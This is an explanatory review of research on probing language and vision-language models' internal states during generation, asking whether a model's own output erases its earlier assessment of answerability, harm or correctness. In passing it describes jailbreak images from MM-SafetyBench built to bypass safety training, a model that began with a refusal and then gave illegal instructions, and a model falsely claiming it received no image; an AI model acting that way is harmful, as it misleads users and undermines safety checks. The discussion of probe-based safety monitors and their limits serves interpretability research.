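# Does a language model's own output overwrite its earlier internal assessment?

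## What a probe reads while a model writes

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the surrounding software picks one, and the model runs again on the text with that token added, so its own output becomes part of its input.

Before a model writes its first word, researchers can often tell from its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, whether a question has an answer, whether the model will get it right, or whether a request is harmful. An internal assessment is a property of this kind that researchers can read from the activations, whether or not the model uses it. Several groups have found the assessment harder to read as the answer grows, and Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) suggested in *The First to Know* that vision-language models lose the information as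 they write. Whether this is right depends on what "lose" means inside a transformer, the network design behind most current language models.

### Generation, hidden states and the cache

Write x for the prompt and y = (y_1, …, y_n) for the answer. The probability of the whole answer is a product with one factor per token:

p(y | x) = ∏ p(y_t | x, y_<t), for t = 1, …, n

Here y_<t is the output prefix, the part of the answer that already exists when the model chooses token t. Nothing in the formula records where the prefix came from. The model conditions on its own mistake in the same way as on a correct word, or on a prefill, which is text that someone else has put at the start of the answer. (Hence exposure bias, the mismatch between training on correct text and generating from the model's own.)

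A language model turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every position. The vector at one layer and one position is called a hidden state. After the last layer, a final map turns the newest position's hidden state into logits, one score per vocabulary item, and a standard formula converts those scores into probabilities. A hidden state usually holds information about more than the next word. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) used single hidden states from GPT-J-6B to predict the tokens beyond the next one with up to 48% accuracy, compared with about 20% for a baseline that used only word-pair frequencies.

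The logits can contain no more information than the final hidden state from which the model computes them. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) state this inequality in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. It matters here because Zhao and colleagues measured their decline in logits, and a signal can fade from the logits but remain in a hidden state below them.

A language model passes information between positions through attention. At every layer, it stores two vectors for each position, a key and a value, in a cache. When it processes a later position, it compares that position with the stored keys and takes in a weighted mix of the values. Each position can draw only on earlier ones, so a hidden state depends only on the text up to its own position, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes. The model's answer therefore cannot change the hidden states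 or cache entries computed for the prompt, although some systems discard old entries to save memory.

### Two positions called "the first token"

Let h_0 be the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Its final layer gives the logits for the first token of the answer. Let h_1 be the hidden state after the model has taken that first token as input. Its final layer gives the logits for the second token.

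Papers use "first token" for both. *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses "first-token hidden states" to mean h_1. Zhao and colleagues use both senses in one paper. Their first-token logits come from h_0, and their hidden states of the first generated token come from h_1. When they compare logits with hidden states, they are therefore also comparing a state before any output with a state after one token of it. That token can matter a great deal, because a reader who sees "Sorry" can guess that a refusal will follow without looking inside the model.

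### Probes and AUC

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from a hidden state or from logits. The usual form is

P(label = 1) = σ(w · h_t + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers fit the weights w and the offset b on labelled examples and leave the language model alone. The position t at which the probe reads is the readout position.

AUC, the most common score for a probe, is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC near 0 is also informative, because reversing the probe's scores would rank the cases almost perfectly.

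Unlike AUC, accuracy depends on the threshold at which a probe switches from "no" to "yes". In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained a small transformer on worked Sudoku solutions. They fitted probes at the end of the puzzle's clues to detect whether a given digit was already in a given row, column or box. When they applied the same probes at later steps, exact-match accuracy fell towards zero, but AUC in the middle layers stayed at 1.0 throughout. As the grid fills, almost every digit is present in almost every row, column and box, so a threshold suited to a sparse grid stops working. Accuracy alone would have made it look as if the model had lost track of the board.

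### What "overwrite" could mean

In the plainest sense, overwriting means the information is gone. The cache preserves the information for the system as a whole, unless the software discards entries, but it might still be gone from the newest hidden state, which determines the next token.

A theorem stands in the way. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, considered transformers of the standard kind, with random initial weights and any finite number of gradient-descent steps. They proved that such a model almost surely gives different inputs different states at the last position:

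s ≠ s′ ⇒ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

where r is the final hidden state at the last position and θ stands for the weights. The state is a very smooth function of the weights, so the weights at which two given inputs collide either make up the whole space or have zero volume. One set of weights that separates the two inputs excludes the first possibility, and ordinary training steps do not push the weights into a region of zero volume. The group also searched for collisions among 100,000 prompts, around five billion pairs, and found none. Rounding the weights to four bits did not produce any either.

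At step t, the input is the prompt plus the output so far. The state h_t therefore determines the prompt and everything the model computed from the prompt, including the original assessment, so the output cannot strictly erase that assessment.

A hidden state can identify the input without making information about it easy to read. A file's checksum also identifies the file, for practical purposes, but nobody can tell a document's topic from its checksum. The group's recovery algorithm reconstructed 20-token prompts perfectly, but it used the hidden states at every position, and they left efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work. They write that when probes fail, missing information is not the reason. This is mathematically correct, so "lost" can only sensibly mean "not easily readable", but the result doesn't help a safety monitor built on a linear probe.

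Even in that sense, a claim of loss needs good evidence. Probes trained at the late position itself should fail even with plenty of data, and the same kind of probe should succeed when someone plants a signal. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, ran this planted-signal check on their probe for a model's final answer, and the probe recovered an artificial answer signal at a tenth of the full dose.

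Overwriting could also mean that the assessment remains in the cache but is no longer readable at the current position. A probe that could read the assessment at h_0 can still read it there later, because h_0 does not change. The cache may lack some of what is readable in h_0, though, because it stores keys and values computed from the hidden states rather than the states themselves. It is an open question whether later positions still use the cached entries. Evidence that they do could come from the assessment becoming readable again at a later position, or from the output changing when an experimenter blocks attention from the answer back to the prompt.

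The remaining possibility is that the assessment stays readable at the current position but no longer controls the output. A probe cannot establish this by itself, because the information it reads may never have controlled the output. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activations at one of nine sentences and asked the model which one they had altered. Early in training, a probe identified the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. Even before training, when the model's weights were random, the probe's accuracy was 37.2%.

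The logits can also contain a label that the output ignores. Ravulapalli and Chadha construct a toy model with two possible answers, 0 and 1. Its logits are (0, −2) when the right answer is 0 and (0, −1) when it is 1. The model always answers 0, even though the second logit always identifies the right answer.

Finding out what governs the output requires intervening in the model. Kniazev and Fijalkow edited the probe directions in their Sudoku model so that a digit appeared to be already in place, and the model's top choice for the next move changed in 99% of cases. If an assessment loses its influence during an answer, such an edit should change the output early in the answer but have little effect later, even though a probe can still read the assessment at the later position.

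### Fixed and refitted probes

Most of the evidence on overwriting comes from probes at successive positions. A researcher can train one probe at a single position and apply it unchanged at others (a fixed probe), or train a new probe at each position (a refitted probe).

When a fixed probe gets worse, the model may still represent the same property, but along a different direction. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated factual from non-factual answers, then tracked it through conversations in which the model plays a role, such as that of a conscious being. On questions about the conversation's topic, the separation reversed, and false answers landed on the "factual" side. Answers to basic science questions stayed roughly where they were.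 Replaying a script that the model had not written had much the same effect, so the text in the context was enough to change the representation.

In ForeSight, Wang and colleagues trained a probe for harmful answers at h_1, found that it did worse at h_0, and concluded that the first written token adds information. That may be right, but the probe was never trained on h_0, so the change of position might explain the lower score.

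Refitting a probe allows it to find the new direction, so a decline in its accuracy is stronger evidence that the information is missing. Ravulapalli and Chadha compared fixed and refitted probes across stages of a model's training rather than positions in an answer, but the same problem arises in both cases. The fixed probe's accuracy changed differently from the refitted probe's, so a trend seen with one kind may not appear with the other. Even a refitted probe's decline doesn't prove that the information is missing, since a more expressive probe, or one trained on more examples, might still find it.

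Both problems can occur together. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Probes from the earlier version still worked at the positions of the text in question, but they transferred only partly at the position where the model forms its answer. In four of six model families, even newly trained probes did worse at the answer position on at least one collection of texts.

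Refitting a probe can also mislead, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows with a game. A model learns a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In ally conversations, the true bit and the expected answer are identical, so a probe trained on them may track either. On one version of the prompt, a probe refitted on ally conversations scored an AUC of 0.080 for the truth in rival conversations. A fixed probe from another version scored 0.986 on the same trials.

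Fifty tokens into a refusal, the model's hidden state reflects the refusal, so a probe trained at that position to identify harmful requests can score well just by detecting the refusal. If a probe refitted late in an answer is still accurate, it may be detecting the text written so far instead of the model's original assessment of the request.

### An example with invented numbers

The words a model is writing can also make a signal hard to detect without removing it. Han and colleagues had a model reason about puzzles with several candidate answers, and probed it just before it first named a wrong candidate. A probe for the candidate about to appear was right 96.6% of the time, while a probe for the eventual answer was right only 22.1% of the time, close to guessing. In another model, on a different task and with a different kind of probe, the final answer was the easier of the two to detect.

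Suppose that a probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests follow two bell curves of equal width, with their centres d standard deviations apart. Take one request of each kind at random. The difference between their scores also follows a bell curve, √2 times as wide, so the chance that the harmful request scores higher is

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Every number from here to the end of the example is invented.

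At h_0, the scores for harmful and harmless requests each have a variance of 1 and their centres lie 2.5 apart, so d = 2.5 and the AUC is about 0.96. Forty tokens later the centres are still 2.5 apart, but the score now also varies with what the model is writing, which adds 5.25 to the variance. The standard deviation becomes √6.25 = 2.5, d falls to 1.0, and the AUC drops to about 0.76. The same probe applied to the saved h_0 still has an AUC of about 0.96.

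If another direction in the later state carries only the word-driven swing, a refitted probe can subtract it and return to an AUC of 0.96. Otherwise, averaging over positions may recover part of the signal. Averaging four positions with independent swings reduces the added variance to about 1.3 and raises the AUC to roughly 0.88.

Averaging hidden states across positions has some benefit in real models. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) asked a language model to imagine the scenes described in captions, then checked how closely its hidden states grouped the captions the way an image model groups the pictures. The average over all generated positions matched better than any single position. It also matched better than the average over the prompt, scoring 0.410 against 0.184 on their scale, so for this kind of content the hidden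 states became more informative as the model wrote.

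## The first-token signal in vision-language models

The claim that a model loses its assessment while it writes goes back to a 2024 study by Zhao and colleagues. They studied vision-language models, which take an image and a text question and answer in text. Using a probe on the logits for the first token, they could predict whether a question was answerable, whether a request was harmful and whether a question rested on a false premise. Probes on the logits for later tokens did worse. The models were small open ones from 2023, so the scores are no guide to current systems.

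### Text-only precursors

The first half of the finding already had a counterpart in text-only models. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave three models passages and questions. When a passage did not contain the answer, the models usually made one up. The researchers scored the models by F1, which combines the share of "unanswerable" verdicts that are right with the share of unanswerable questions that the model identifies. The 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scored 37.3 out of 100 on SQuAD 2.0, a set of hand-written questions, and 5.7 on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. When the prompt mentioned that a question might be unanswerable, the scores rose to 91.5 and 85.6.

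The group then trained linear probes on the final-layer hidden state at the first generated token, using 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions for each model and dataset. Without any hint in the prompt, the probes' F1 ranged from 75.5 to 90.4. Given the mix of questions in the test sets, labeling every question unanswerable would score about 67 on SQuAD, 57 on the multi-step questions of MuSiQue and 82 on Natural Questions. The probes' 86 or 87 on Natural Questions is therefore a modest improvement over that baseline, while their 90 on SQuAD is a large one. Probes trained on one dataset also worked on the others, though less well, so they were not relying only on the quirks of a single dataset.

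Slobodkin and colleagues also tested whether the model used the information. In Flan-UL2, they edited the hidden state at the first generation step so that no linear classifier could recover answerability from it. The model's F1 at recognising unanswerable SQuAD questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2. The edit also lowered exact-match accuracy on answerable questions, but by less, from 87.1% to 82.0%. This is better evidence than a probe score that an assessment influences the output, at least at the first step.

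According to a footnote in the same paper, a probe on the averaged states of all generated tokens performed worse than a probe on the first token alone. Zhao and colleagues later proposed that the decline they had reported explains this result. But averaging gave a better match for imagined scenes, so its effect seems to depend on the property being measured.

Zhao and colleagues cite a second precursor, *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which they mistakenly describe as a study of the first generated token. Qian, Zhang and colleagues fed labelled sentences to a 7-billion-parameter model and probed the last token of each sentence, so the model had generated nothing. They did this at all 32 layers of 360 snapshots from the model's training. The labels covered truthfulness, toxicity, privacy, stereotypes and whether the capital letters were scrambled.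 Probe accuracy rose early in training and then fluctuated, and it was highest in the middle layers.

Qian and colleagues then computed the average difference between the activations for true and false statements halfway through training. Adding this difference to the finished chat model's activations raised the share of truthful answers on the TruthfulQA benchmark from 39% to 73%. Because they added it at every step of generation, the result does not show whether the start of an answer matters more than the rest.

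### Seven models and three tasks

Zhao and colleagues tested LLaVA-v1.5 in two sizes, InstructBLIP, mPLUG-Owl, LLaMA-Adapter V2, Multi-Modal GPT and MiniGPT-4. Their unanswerable questions came from VizWiz, a collection of photographs taken by blind people who also recorded a question about each one. Some photographs lack the detail needed for an answer. They used 20,523 VizWiz examples for training and 4,319 for testing.

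For harmful requests, the researchers used MM-SafetyBench, which pairs 1,680 unsafe questions with images meant to bypass a model's safety training. The benchmark contains no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Mixing in ordinary questions from other benchmarks made the task too easy, so the researchers had GPT-4 write 1,800 safe questions and turned them into image-question pairs in the same style. The probe's training set had 130 unsafe and 90 safe examples from these collections, plus 1,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA's training data.

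The false-premise questions followed a benchmark called MAD-Bench. A typical one asks what the three cats are doing when the picture shows two. The original data were not public, so the group recreated them with GPT-4, added normal questions, and trained the probe on 100 of each.

The probe was a logistic regression on the whole vector of logits, which for LLaVA has 32,000 numbers per example. On the original questions, which gave no hint of a problem, the first-token probe for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA reached an AUC (on a 100-point scale) of 90.05 for unanswerable questions, 97.03 for harmful requests and 97.19 for false premises. But the model still complied with 70.8% of the harmful requests and accepted 80% of the false premises, as judged by GPT-4. Probe results were similar for the other models, and the AUC for false premises ranged from 91.22 to 98.78 across all seven.

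When the prompt asked LLaVA-7B whether carrying out an instruction could cause harm, the model's yes-or-no preference had an AUC of 44.02, slightly worse than guessing. A probe on the same logits, the model's scores for possible first words, had an AUC of 96.69, so the logits contained information that the model did not use when choosing its first word.

The signal was also present before the model had written anything. In the supplement, Zhao and colleagues probed the hidden states of the last input token. Probes on the final layers did about as well as the first-token logits, and probes on the middle layers did better.

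### The decline and the recovery

To follow the signal through the answer, the group trained a new logistic regression on the logits at each output position. Performance went down gradually after the first token. They plot this as a difference from the first-token score and give no numbers for it. Because they refitted the probe each time, a direction that had gone out of date cannot explain the decline. (Text-only models show a similar dip while they answer factual questions.)

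They suggest that the model has the most information at the start of its response but may "fool itself and lose that gradually". They also suggest that a model conditioned on its own words becomes increasingly confident in them.

Greater confidence alone would not produce this result. If every logit doubled, the next-token probabilities would become much more concentrated, but a refitted probe could halve its weights and do exactly as well as before. In the supplement, a probe on log-probabilities nearly matched the one on logits, while a probe on probabilities did significantly worse. Converting logits to probabilities shrinks the differences between unlikely words to almost nothing, so much of the signal probably lies in the relative scores of words that the model would hardly ever choose. A refitted probe would get worse only if the pattern of those scores changed or other variation obscured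 it.

An obvious source of such variation is how far each answer has progressed. At the first position, every answer is about to begin. Ten tokens later, one answer is in the middle of a list of colours and another is finishing a sentence, so their logits differ. The false-premise probe had 32,000 inputs but only 200 training examples. The VizWiz probe had about a hundred times as many examples, so if a shortage of data were the main problem, its decline should shrink as the training set grows. Probing hidden states at later tokens would also help to settle this, but the group probed them only for the last input token and the first generated one, so its later-token result concerns only the logits.

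The probe's performance also rose again later, and at the token that ends the answer it was competitive with the first-token probe's. If the model's own words had permanently destroyed the information, performance should have been worst at this last token, because it comes after all of them.

This recovery is strong evidence against permanent loss, but it doesn't show where the late signal comes from. Attention to the cached prompt may make the original assessment readable again. The probe may instead be detecting the content of the finished answer, since instructions for an illegal activity are good evidence that the user requested them. Attaching the same fixed answer to every request, harmful or not, and probing at its end would distinguish these explanations, because any remaining signal would have to come from the prompt.

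### CLIP and the bias in the datasets

Zhao and colleagues themselves raise the most serious objection to their result, which is that a classifier can do nearly as well without LLaVA's first-token logits. LLaVA processes images with CLIP, an older model that doesn't generate answers. CLIP turns images and short texts into vectors, called embeddings, with a picture and its caption close together. A linear classifier on CLIP embeddings had an AUC of 86.19 for unanswerable questions, 95.29 for harmful requests and 91.21 for false premises. Using LLaVA's first-token logits instead improved these scores by about 4, 2 and 6 points.

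Classifiers that saw only the image or only the text also performed strongly, although the tasks by definition require both. The group found that the harmful requests contained phrases such as "without leaving a trace" and "nearly impossible to detect", which never occurred in the safe ones, and that the harmful images were gloomier and darker. A probe can score well on such data by recognising the style of the examples, whether or not the model has assessed anything.

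The objection does not apply equally to all three tasks. In VizWiz, questions are often unanswerable because the photograph is poor, so a probe that detects poor photographs is partly detecting unanswerable questions. For harmful requests, the darkness of the pictures is a by-product of how the benchmark's makers generated them. For false premises, GPT-4 wrote the deceptive and normal questions from different instructions, so their wording may differ in ways unrelated to the image.

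First-token logits also carry much image information unrelated to whether the model should answer. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues asked LLaVA to name the main object in photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. LLaVA's answers were correct 57.12% of the time. A classifier trained on its first-token logits, with 16 images per category, reached 67.62%, and CLIP without extra training reached 76.20%. The logits retain much, but not all, of the information CLIP encodes.

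All of this affects the decline as well as the first-token result. If the early probe was mostly detecting gloomy pictures and telltale phrases, then the signal that fades as the answer gets longer is a trace of the input's style, and there may have been no judgement for the model's output to overwrite.

Zhao and colleagues propose to fix this by asking two questions about the same image, one answerable and one not, so that information from the image alone doesn't help the probe. Their wider aim is a dataset in which the text alone doesn't help either, which requires pairing each question with two images as well. For example, suppose two photographs each show a mug beside a book. Only the writing on the mug is legible in photograph A, and only the book's title is legible in photograph B. Question 1 asks what is written on the mug, and question 2 asks for the book's title. Pairs A1 and B2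 are answerable, while A2 and B1 are not.

A linear classifier on separate image and text embeddings gives each pair a score of the form f(image) + g(question). Its total for the answerable pairs is

f(A) + g(1) + f(B) + g(2)

and its total for the unanswerable pairs contains the same four terms. The average scores are identical, so the classifier cannot separate the two groups. A probe on LLaVA's logits that still succeeded would have to be using something the model had computed by combining the question with the picture. Running that probe at every output position would then show whether this computed assessment, and not just the style of the input, becomes harder to read.

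### Replacing the opening words

Zhao and colleagues also put the first-token probe to practical use. The software computes the logits for the first token and passes them to the probe. If the probe fires, the software discards the model's own first token and inserts a template, for example "Sorry, answering your question will generate harmful content, because". The model then continues from there. (Later work, including ForeSight, also forecasts harmful answers from first-token states.)

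The published examples are mixed. Given an unanswerable question, LLaVA continued the template and explained why the image did not contain the answer. Asked about green teddy bears on a sled, MiniGPT-4 continued the template by falsely claiming that it had received no image. In the jailbreak example, the model first said that the request was illegal and then began to give instructions for the illegal activity.

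That last case is some evidence against the idea that a model simply goes along with whatever it has already written, because the output prefix was a refusal and the model complied anyway. A single example can't show how often this happens, only that it can. The method also doesn't show whether the model's own assessment could have controlled the answer, because an outside classifier makes the decision and the method implements it by inserting words.

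### Newer models

The first-token half of the finding also holds in more recent systems. *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open vision-language models with roughly 2 to 12 billion parameters, including Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL. It used probes on each model's hidden states, before the model had written anything, to predict whether its answer would contain a hallucination, meaning a claim that conflicts with the image or the facts. At the last token of the question, the final-layer probe had an AUC of 0.87 on average, with 0.93 for Gemma 3 but only 0.61 for FastVLM.

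Kogilathota and colleagues also trained probes on the image features alone. These averaged 0.69, so the state that combines image and question was much more informative than the image features, and the gap was wider than the one between LLaVA and CLIP. The dataset problem remains, though. The 10,000 questions come from six benchmarks, some designed to cause errors, and a probe may be able to predict how likely an error is by identifying which benchmark a question came from. Ruling that out would require a text-only baseline.

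Even a clean result of this kind would show only that the information is present. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni et al., 2026) asked three vision-language models whether an object was in a picture and told them to reply in one word. The two highest logits, for "Yes" and "No", mostly carried information that affects the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the image. Probes given more of the first-token logits could also recover details irrelevant to the question. From the response to "is there a blue sphere?", a probe could read the sphere's size and whether it was metal or rubber, though the model does not need to assess the material to answer. Zhao and colleagues gave their probes all 32,000 logits, so "harmful" could be readable there in the same incidental way.

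Neither of these studies looks at later tokens, so neither tests the decline. The closest thing to a replication is a paper on hallucination, *The Hidden Life of Tokens* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which tracked how vision-language models rank the words in their vocabulary during generation and found a gradual loss of visual information. This suggests a less dramatic explanation for the decline. If the logits depend less on the image as the answer grows, any probe that relies on the image will get worse, even if the model's assessment of the request has not changed.

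Later positions carry a different kind of readable information. *TruthPrInt* (2025) reports that the hidden state just before an object's name reliably indicates whether the model is about to hallucinate that object. But this information concerns the next word, and a model could represent it well even if its assessment of the whole request were hard to read. Some of the signal may not come from the image. In *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025), a hallucination classifier beat the baseline even when its hidden states came from a run without the image. The paper attributes this to hallucinations being more common at some positions in a caption than at others, which would make position a shortcut for the classifier, as in the CLIP problem.

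*First Logit Boosting* (2026) presents a method for countering the fading of visual information. The method saves the logits of the first generated token and adds them to the logits at every later step, which reduces the number of objects the model invents. This reduction would be expected if the early logits restore information about the image. But the paper also attributes part of the effect to the word "The", which has a stabilising influence when the added logits favour it. The reduction therefore does not prove on its own that the model had lost visual information.

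## Truthfulness signals while a model answers factual questions

When text-only models answer factual questions, the truthfulness signal similarly weakens early in the answer, but it becomes stronger than it was at the start at the words that state the answer. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found this in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* by training probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct.

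The researchers tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The ten datasets covered trivia, Google searches, film roles, arithmetic, multi-step questions with and without a supporting passage, two sets of pronoun puzzles, logical relations between sentences, and the sentiment of film reviews. The models answered in free text, always choosing the most probable next token (greedy decoding). The researchers excluded refusals, labelled the remaining answers right or wrong, and trained a separate linear probe for each layer at each position from the end of the question to the end of the answer.

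Answers differ in length, so tokens at the same position in two answers have little in common. To line the answers up, the group located the "exact answer tokens", the tokens that determine whether an answer is correct. They searched the text for the reference answer, and if an open-ended answer didn't contain it, they had Mistral-7B-Instruct pick out the phrase that gave the answer. They therefore often located right and wrong answers by different methods, which might give a probe a small clue about correctness.

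The signal was strong just after the prompt, weakened as the model wrote, and peaked at the answer tokens. It rose again near the end, though not as high. Almost all the models and datasets showed this pattern. These are the AUCs for the two instruction-trained models on three of the datasets:

| Model | Dataset | End of question | Last token | Answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
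| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Winobias (pronouns) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Math | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Winobias (pronouns) | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Math | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The signal was weaker at the last token than at the end of the question only in Mistral's trivia answers. With Llama, it was stronger at the last token on all three datasets.

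### One answer, position by position

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Connecticut and the model replies, "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". A probe at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, might detect that the state is familiar to the model, or that the model usually gets questions about capitals right.

The next five words, "The capital of Connecticut is", repeat the question. The model could write the same words before a wrong answer such as "New Haven", so a reader can't tell from them which city will follow. The signal is typically weaker in this part of an answer.

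Orgad and colleagues got better results slightly later than "is", once the model had taken the answer as input, even though the hidden state at "is" produces the logits for "Hartford". If an answer spans several tokens, the last one works better than the first, and the token just after the answer works about as well as the last. By then, the hidden state can combine the name "Hartford" with information that attention draws from the question.

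The signal falls again at the words "an iconic city", which could describe many places. It partly recovers at the end, when the model can attend to the complete answer.

### What a probe can predict before and after the answer

The early and late peaks may reflect different things. Let c(q) be the chance that the model answers question q correctly when it samples tokens according to their probabilities. Two samples from the same prompt can give one right answer and one wrong answer, but both start from the same h_0. A probe at h_0 must give them the same score, so at best it can estimate c(q).

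This limits the AUC of even a perfect early probe. For example (with invented numbers), suppose that a model answers half of the questions correctly 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Among correct answers, 75% come from the easy half, compared with 12.5% of wrong answers. A probe that perfectly separates easy questions from hard ones then has an AUC of

0.75 × 0.875 + ½ × (0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 0.875) ≈ 0.81

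where the second term counts ties as half. A probe at the answer token could do better without the model having had any doubt to resolve about how hard the question was, because the probe can now assess the particular answer.

Orgad and colleagues tested whether late probes do this. They sampled 30 answers to each question and kept the one that the answer-token probe rated most likely to be correct. Accuracy improved on all three datasets, and by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions, including ones that Mistral usually answered wrongly or where its answers were split between a right and a wrong one. A probe at h_0 could only have chosen among the 30 at random.

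They conclude that a model can encode which answer is correct and still produce a wrong one. But the state that marks "New Haven" as wrong exists only after the model has written "New Haven", so it could not have influenced that choice. It could at most lead the model to correct itself afterwards.

The argument about shared states also applies less strictly to the AUCs in the table. With greedy decoding, the prompt determines the whole answer, so h_0 in principle determines whether the answer is right. The peak at the answer token means correctness is easier to read once the model has written the answer.

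### Semantic entropy before and after the answer

To find out whether an early assessment survives, it helps to probe for something that the answer cannot change. Semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers vary in meaning, is suitable. Researchers sample ten answers to a question, use a second model to group those that imply each other, and compute

H = −∑ p_k log p_k

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. If all ten answers mean "Paris", the entropy is 0. If all ten differ, it is about 2.3 (using natural logarithms). The value depends on the question and the model, whichever answer the model goes on to write.

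Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained linear probes to distinguish high from low semantic entropy using the hidden state either before the first token of the answer or at its last token. On four question sets and four models, including Llama-2-70B, the last-token probes had AUCs between 0.7 and 0.95, and the probes before the answer did slightly worse. The answer made the signal a little easier to read rather than overwriting it, perhaps because an obscure or odd answer suggests that the model was uncertain.

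These answers averaged about 15 characters, which leaves little room for a decline. But probes on Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B still worked well at both positions when answers were about 100 characters long. With these longer answers, the best scores came more often from middle layers. The group suggests that the last layers mostly encode information about the next word, which in a longer answer often has little to do with the overall uncertainty. They did not probe the middle of the answers, so a temporary dip like the one in the correctness signal remains possible.

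One question set, on biomedicine, contained many yes-or-no questions. Such questions tend to have low semantic entropy, so a probe can do well just by recognising them. To check that the probes were measuring more than the type of question, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B trivia questions along with passages that made the answers easy to find. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although its training had included no questions with passages.

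Correctness is also partly predictable at the start of an answer. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, predicted it with about 75% accuracy from activations at the first output token in six models. The improvement over always guessing the more common label varied by model. On trivia questions, their best hidden-state classifier reached 78.5% for Gemma 2 9B, compared with 73.5% from guessing, and 78.2% for Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 56.7%.

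The probing method can matter more than whether the probe is applied before or after the answer. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, inserted a few trainable vectors into the input of Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters and trained them together with a linear probe. This method, applied before the answer, beat an ordinary linear probe applied after it in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. But the inserted vectors change the model's computation, so the signal may not be as easy to read when the model runs normally.

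### Blocking attention to the question

A signal at the answer token could come from the question, the answer's wording, or both. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) separated these sources in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, using four sets of factual questions and 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

The researchers trained probes to detect wrong answers, then prevented later tokens from attending to the key words of the question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina" in "What is the capital of South Carolina?" They did this at every layer up to the one with the probe. They classed the signal as question-anchored if the block flipped the probe's prediction and as answer-anchored if it didn't. The probe's probability changed substantially for question-anchored signals and hardly at all for answer-anchored ones. Blocking randomly chosen question words had little effect.

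Some of this contrast follows from sorting the cases by how they responded to the block, but two other interventions produced the same contrast. When the group replaced the question's key words with those of another question, the probe's predictions flipped more often in question-anchored cases. When they ran the model on the answer alone, the probe's output changed considerably for question-anchored cases and stayed nearly the same for answer-anchored ones.

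In the question-anchored cases, the signal that a probe reads at the answer depends on information that attention carries over from the question. Later positions therefore still use the cached prompt, at least in producing that signal. The experiment doesn't show whether the model reuses its original assessment. The answer token might draw on an assessment at h_0, or the model might compare the answer with the question afresh. The block doesn't separate these possibilities because it also hid the key words from the rest of the prompt, including its last token, and so changed h_0. Blocking the answer's attention to the last prompt token alone, and then to the question words alone, would help distinguish them.

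In answer-anchored cases, the probe may only be responding to an implausible claim. This is useful for catching errors, but it isn't evidence that an earlier assessment persisted.

Luo and colleagues also found that question-anchored answers were more often correct and concerned better-known subjects. They infer that models rely on the question when they have the relevant knowledge, and that the signal otherwise comes from patterns in the answer. Part of this finding may have a simpler explanation. If hiding the question always pushes the probe towards "wrong", only answers it first classed as right would flip, and those would tend to be more accurate and concern more familiar subjects anyway. Comparing question-anchored answers with the rest only among answers the probe first classed as right would test this.

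A probe could distinguish the two kinds of case with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.93 in three of the models. The researchers used the probe's predictions to adjust the attention from the answer to the question, which raised the AUC for detecting Llama-3-8B's errors on Natural Questions from 0.70 to 0.79.

### Reading at the end of the first sentence

Locating the exact answer tokens often requires a second language model. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) instead read the hidden state at the end of the first sentence, which software finds by searching for a full stop that isn't part of an abbreviation or a number.

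On five question sets, with answers of up to 30 tokens, the average AUC for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 0.725 at the last token and 0.875 at the end of the first sentence. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the figures were 0.853 and 0.869. The gap was smaller for Mistral because it usually stopped after one sentence, whereas Llama often continued to the token limit, repeating itself, going off topic or sometimes contradicting itself. For example, when asked whether two men had the same nationality, Llama began with "No", then wrote that both were American and concluded that the answer was yes.

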